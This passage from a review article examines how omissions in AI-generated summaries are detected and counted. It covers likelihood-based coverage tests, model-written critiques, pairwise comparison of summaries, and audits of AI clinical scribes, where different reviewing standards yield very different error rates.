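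Write $X$ for the source, $X'$ for the altered source and $s_1, \ldots, s_T$ for the words or word pieces of the summary $S$. The average log-likelihood of the summary is

$$\ell(S \mid X) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(s_t \mid X, s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}),$$

and the test measures the drop $\ell(S \mid X) - \ell(S \mid X')$. A small drop suggests that the summary omits the fact. The full method averages the drop over as many as three different replacements.

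The researchers tested it on 80 pairs of summaries. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact, and the other omitted it or made it vaguer. The AUC ranged from 0.764 to 0.825 across four language models. The best of the other methods they tried reached 0.640, although several of those were simplified versions of published methods.

Two controls show that the result depends on the chosen fact. When the researchers used changes meant for other examples, the AUC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553. Deleting an unrelated passage also gave results near chance. Deleting the chosen fact worked about as well as replacing it, so carefully matched replacements may be unnecessary.

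A bigger problem is that the likelihood of a summary can fall because the source's wording has changed, even if its meaning hasn't. To adjust for this, the researchers subtracted the drop caused by paraphrases with the same meaning. With a single replacement, the AUC was 0.713–0.779 before the adjustment and 0.591–0.624 after it. Four of the 80 pairs had no usable paraphrase, so the two sets of results cover slightly different examples, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall. Much of the original signal seems to come from shared wording.

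This is a serious weakness because a good summary often rewords its source. The method also helps with the easiest part of the problem, which is checking whether a summary contains a chosen fact. A person can usually do that by reading the summary. COVERAGE-TRACE could automate the check in a fact-list pipeline, but it doesn't help decide which facts to test.

### Critiques from a model

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues ran an early test of whether model critiques help people judge summaries. They trained language models on critiques written by people, then asked human reviewers to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of particular aspects of a text. In half the conditions, reviewers also saw up to eight model critiques, which they could adopt or edit.

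With this help, reviewers found about 50% more flaws. Most of the model's critiques were about coverage, and reviewers' critiques of coverage increased more than any other kind. They criticized 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% without help, and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

To check whether reviewers had simply accepted bad critiques, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the critiques written with help to be valid, and 73% of those written without it, so the additional critiques were about as good as the others. But reviewers with help still missed more than half of the planted flaws, and not all of those flaws were omissions.

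Another experiment tested whether the models could explain the flaws they detected. A model wrote two summaries, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. In one, they kept the summary that the model rated less likely to have a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each summary, people judged how serious the critiques were, and the researchers kept the summary with the less serious critique. The model's direct ratings selected better summaries than the critiques did, and this remained true for larger models.

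This suggests that the models had information about quality they didn't put into their critiques. Some of it may have had little to do with content. Saunders and colleagues note that a model could recognize a particular writer's style and predict that this person's summaries tended to be worse. The gap also depended on the task, and selection by critique did better for addition and reading comprehension.

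More recent systems ask for a narrower kind of critique that names a missing fact. The handwritten prompt that Fox and colleagues tested also asked the judge to list critical omissions in its own words. Using that list to flag notes caught 9.6% of omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. In the OmitEHR trial, at least one clinician confirmed 56% of the suggested omissions. Specific omissions reported by these systems are worth checking, but a report of no omissions offers little reassurance, given the 9.6% catch rate.

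### Comparing rival summaries

A reader who can't say how good a summary is may still be able to say which of two is better. Comparing them may also reveal an omission. If only one summary mentions an allergy, the reader can point to that sentence instead of having to notice the gap unaided.

The clinical-note tests give indirect evidence that this could help. The best of the eight ordinary judges scored each note separately, but it still did slightly better on omissions when the flawed and clean notes came from the same consultation. Using the same consultation removes differences unrelated to the omission, such as the difficulty of the case. Showing a judge both notes together might help more, but Fu and colleagues found that models often missed deleted lines even when given the original.

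People don't always agree on comparisons either. Agreement was around 75% in Saunders and colleagues' work. The researchers first tried to measure the benefit of model assistance by asking people to compare answers, but found this harder to work with than asking for flaws.

A critique can also help produce a rival summary. Saunders and colleagues had models rewrite their summaries in response to critiques. The larger models' rewrites improved on the originals, particularly when the researchers first selected the most helpful of several critiques. But rewriting the summary several times without a critique and keeping the best version may have worked better. Either method can show that the first summary wasn't optimal, provided the rewrite is correctly judged to be better.

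Comparing two summaries shows only which of them is better. With the four facts and a limit of 25 words, there are twelve feasible summaries, counting the empty one. The summary with A and C, worth 24, beats ten of the other eleven and loses only to the one with A, B and D, worth 25. A reviewer who compared it with just those ten would see it win every time, even though it isn't optimal.

For longer sources, a reviewer can only sample the rival summaries. If a summary beats 100 independent drafts from the same model, and every comparison is correct, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of that model's drafts would be better. This helps in choosing among drafts, but it doesn't cover summaries the model would never write, such as one that connects a patient's rash to a new medicine when every draft misses the link.

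If a judge prefers the better summary in only 75% of comparisons, even an optimal summary would lose about 25 out of 100. A reviewer would have to examine the summaries that beat it to tell real improvements from the judge's mistakes.

When a summary has several readers, there may be no overall winner. Suppose a doctor ranks three summaries X, Y, Z, a pharmacist ranks them Y, Z, X, and a clerk ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each summary therefore loses a majority vote to another, even though every reader has a clear favourite. More comparisons won't resolve this, so someone has to decide whose needs the summary should serve.

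## Audits of summaries in use

Researchers who delete a fact from a note know what is missing, but an auditor reading an ordinary AI-written note has to decide what should have been included. Published audits differ in how they make this decision. The most detailed ones cover AI scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Most of these audits used acted or scripted consultations rather than real ones in a clinic.

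### Three audits in which omissions dominate

Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024), in *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, tested ChatGPT-4 on 14 consultations in which trained actors played the patients. They gave it each transcript three times, asking only for a note in a standard clinical format, and got 42 notes. Two clinical experts had listed the elements that each note should report, and any missing element counted as an omission. Omissions made up 86.3% of all errors.

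Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of the same 14 consultations to four commercial scribes and a free one. The vendors disclose little about the models they use. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors in the notes. The researchers graded the notes against lists of key elements from the earlier project, so the two audits don't provide independent evidence about what a note should contain.

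Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) did not use such a list in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*. They turned recordings of 11 real consultations into scripts, which medical residents and researchers read aloud to two unnamed commercial products. The residents then looked for errors in the 44 draft notes. They counted an omission when the model had left out "key information", and they decided what was key. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

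The share of errors that are omissions doesn't show how much a note leaves out. If a product's notes contain ten omissions and ten invented statements, the omission share is 50%. If the developer removes eight of the invented statements, the share rises to 83%, although the notes omit as much as before.

Some of the omissions may also have been reasonable condensing. Kernberg and colleagues' examples include a note that doesn't recommend hospital admission for a patient with pneumonia and another that doesn't mention appetite or blood in the vomit. Both count as omissions. The figures for the five scribes suggest that a fixed list penalizes short notes:

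| Scribe | Average length (words) | Listed elements omitted | Errors of commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 446 | 13.3% | 1.9% |
| B | 491 | 17.9% | 1.9% |
| C | 516 | 17.3% | 0.9% |
| D | 495 | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| E (free) | 271 | 34.1% | 6.9% |

Scribe E wrote by far the shortest notes and omitted about twice as many elements as most of the others. But it also made more errors of commission, and Scribe A omitted the fewest elements despite writing the second-shortest notes, so length alone can't explain Scribe E's errors.

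In Kernberg and colleagues' audit, ChatGPT-4 reported nearly 30% of the elements correctly in only one or two of its three notes on the same consultation. Such erratic omissions don't fit well with deliberate condensing, because a model that left details out for being unimportant would presumably leave out the same ones each time.

Anderson and colleagues also had two clinicians rate the possible harm from each error. Cases had an average of 16.4 errors, of which 3.0 could have caused moderate or severe harm. Nine of the 13 most dangerous errors involved omissions. For example, two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy.

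### A census of three products

A larger audit found a much lower share of omissions. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, 102 from public collections of simulated consultations and 40 that the researchers wrote. One product wrote two notes per consultation, and the three products together produced 565 notes.

A language model searched each note twelve times, usually for one particular kind of fault. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Two models from different developers then checked each of these against the note and the transcript, with instructions to reject a finding if they could reasonably defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes. Several findings often described the same mistake, so the researchers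 estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a clinic might have supplied names, sexes and dates. Excluding the findings about invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

Omissions made up only 23.1% of the findings, compared with 54% to 86.3% in the earlier audits. One scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis. In one consultation, the doctor says the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis, and the note includes the resulting advice but not the diagnosis.

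The share of omissions was low even though the search for them produced 1,284 candidates, more than any other targeted search. The reviewing models accepted only 6.1% of these, compared with 24.6% of the candidates from the search for invented content. A reviewer can tell from the transcript alone whether a statement is invented, but not whether a missing fact belonged in the note. If the reviewers had accepted both kinds at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest category.

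To see why the reviewers had rejected so many, Fox and colleagues had a model classify 40 of the rejected omissions:

| Reason for rejecting the omission | Number |
|---|---|
| The missing fact was not important enough | 17 |
| This kind of note doesn't need it | 9 |
| The note states it elsewhere | 10 |
| The transcript never contained it | 1 |
| No good reason: the rejection was a mistake | 3 |

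In 26 of the 40 cases, the fact was missing from the note and the reviewers decided that the note did not need it. The classifying model was also one of the original reviewers, so it was partly assessing its own decisions. A physician who was one of the paper's authors checked ten of the rejections, gave a verdict on eight, and agreed with all eight.

### The same notes under different standards

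Fox and colleagues then measured how much their own standard had affected the count. They had one of the two reviewing models rejudge 115 of the notes, with 1,295 possible errors, under a lenient instruction. The model now had to keep a possible error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, the notes and the transcripts stayed the same.

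| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors accepted | Notes with an error | Omissions among accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Reviewers find an error in either just over a quarter of these notes or nearly all of them, depending on the instruction they are given. Changing the reviewing model while keeping the strict instruction doubles the rate. The published figures imply that the strict panel accepted about 8% of candidate omissions and the lenient reviewer about 72%.

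Clinicians seem closer to the lenient standard, at least when someone points out a possible error. Two clinicians separately reviewed a total of 33 findings that the panel had accepted and 13 that it had rejected, without knowing which were which. They judged 45 of the 46 to be genuine errors, including all 13 rejected ones. This supports the accuracy of the published findings, but such high agreement may also mean that the clinicians were inclined to agree with whatever they were shown.

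Clinicians who work without such prompts appear to find far fewer errors. The census paper cites a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, who compared one scribe's notes with clinicians' notes on 385 simulated consultations in five countries. On the same AI-written notes, unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% and a calibrated automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. These rates alone don't show whether the clinicians overlooked errors or saw the same passages and considered them acceptable. All the preprint's authors work for the scribe's vendor, but the fourfold difference is between two ways of counting errors, and it would matter even if the product were excellent.

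The standard also affects checks of faithfulness. In another vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reasonable clinical inferences were counted as supported by the source. If a hospital compares one vendor's 6% error rate with another's 24%, the difference may therefore reflect how the vendors' reviewers define an error more than how accurate their scribes are.

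### Counts from clinics and patient records

Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of clinical notes created by ambient listening generative AI*, asked physicians to evaluate AI drafts of notes on their own clinic visits. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians reported accidental omissions in 18% of 356 notes, and the corresponding figure in the census is 15.4%. This is the fairest comparison between the census and an earlier audit, because both figures count notes rather than errors. But the similarity could be a coincidence, since the physicians had been in the room, while the census relied on language models with a transcript.

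In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians rated 494 notes from their own visits. They gave one of the top two ratings to 82.5% of the notes for thoroughness, described in the survey as having no critical omissions, and to 86.6% for accuracy. These ratings depend partly on memory, since a clinician who has forgotten a detail won't notice that it's missing from the note.

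Other audits cover summaries of patient records, which may run to hundreds of pages. Lin and colleagues cite one in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five hallucinations across 147 summaries. They cite another in which 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations. For the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, the review *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* reports omissions in 25 of 100 clinical summaries and hallucinations in two. Newer models may have reduced hallucinations more than omissions, but these studies used different records and reviewers, so they can't establish a trend.

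Incorrect statements can outnumber omissions. *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* describes an assistant that drafts notes when surgical teams hand patients over to intensive care. Among 18 errors in five notes, incorrect statements were the most common kind.

None of these counts shows whether doctors would have written more complete notes themselves, and direct comparisons conflict. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors compared 18 pairs of notes and rated the AI versions higher for thoroughness (4.56 out of 5, versus 3.94). UW Medicine (2026) describes a comparison on five recorded visits in which notes from 11 AI scribes scored lower than notes from 18 human clinicians, particularly on thoroughness. Both studies used versions of the same rating scale. Fox and colleagues report that two raters'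 scores on that scale had a correlation of only 0.07 for an earlier set of emergency notes, so small differences in these ratings mean little.

### Answer keys outside medicine

Chen and colleagues report a similar imbalance in a deployed system unrelated to clinical notes. The system used answer keys written by language models, and the researchers examined 43,227 scored items. Among the errors in the keys, correct answers that were missing outnumbered incorrect answers that had been included by ten to one. This count depends on judges' opinions of which answers were acceptable, whereas in the researchers' experiments a program could check the keys.

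The parallel with summaries is limited. An answer key has no word limit, so leaving out a correct answer is always a mistake, whereas a summary has to leave out most of its source. The collection shows that language models can produce incomplete lists in ordinary use, but it doesn't show how often they omit the wrong things from summaries.

### Was the note right to leave it out?

An audit can show that a note lacks a particular fact and, under a stated standard, how often such gaps occur. *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and other fields, treats what the writer can safely omit as a matter of judgement. The annotation studies found that such judgements often differ.

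In the four-fact example, the best possible summary within the 30-word limit contains A, C and D and is worth 27. Another summary within the limit contains A, B and D and is worth 25. An auditor who counts omissions against a list of all four facts would give both the same score, because each omits one fact.

A clinical note rarely has a strict word limit, but each added line takes time to read and can make an important one harder to find. To argue that a concise note should have included a fact, an auditor would have to show that the fact was useful enough to the next reader to justify the added length. The auditor could give some doctors the note and others the full transcript, then compare their decisions about the patient, much as Sparck Jones suggested for librarians choosing books. The scribe audits examined the notes but didn't test what another doctor would do with them.
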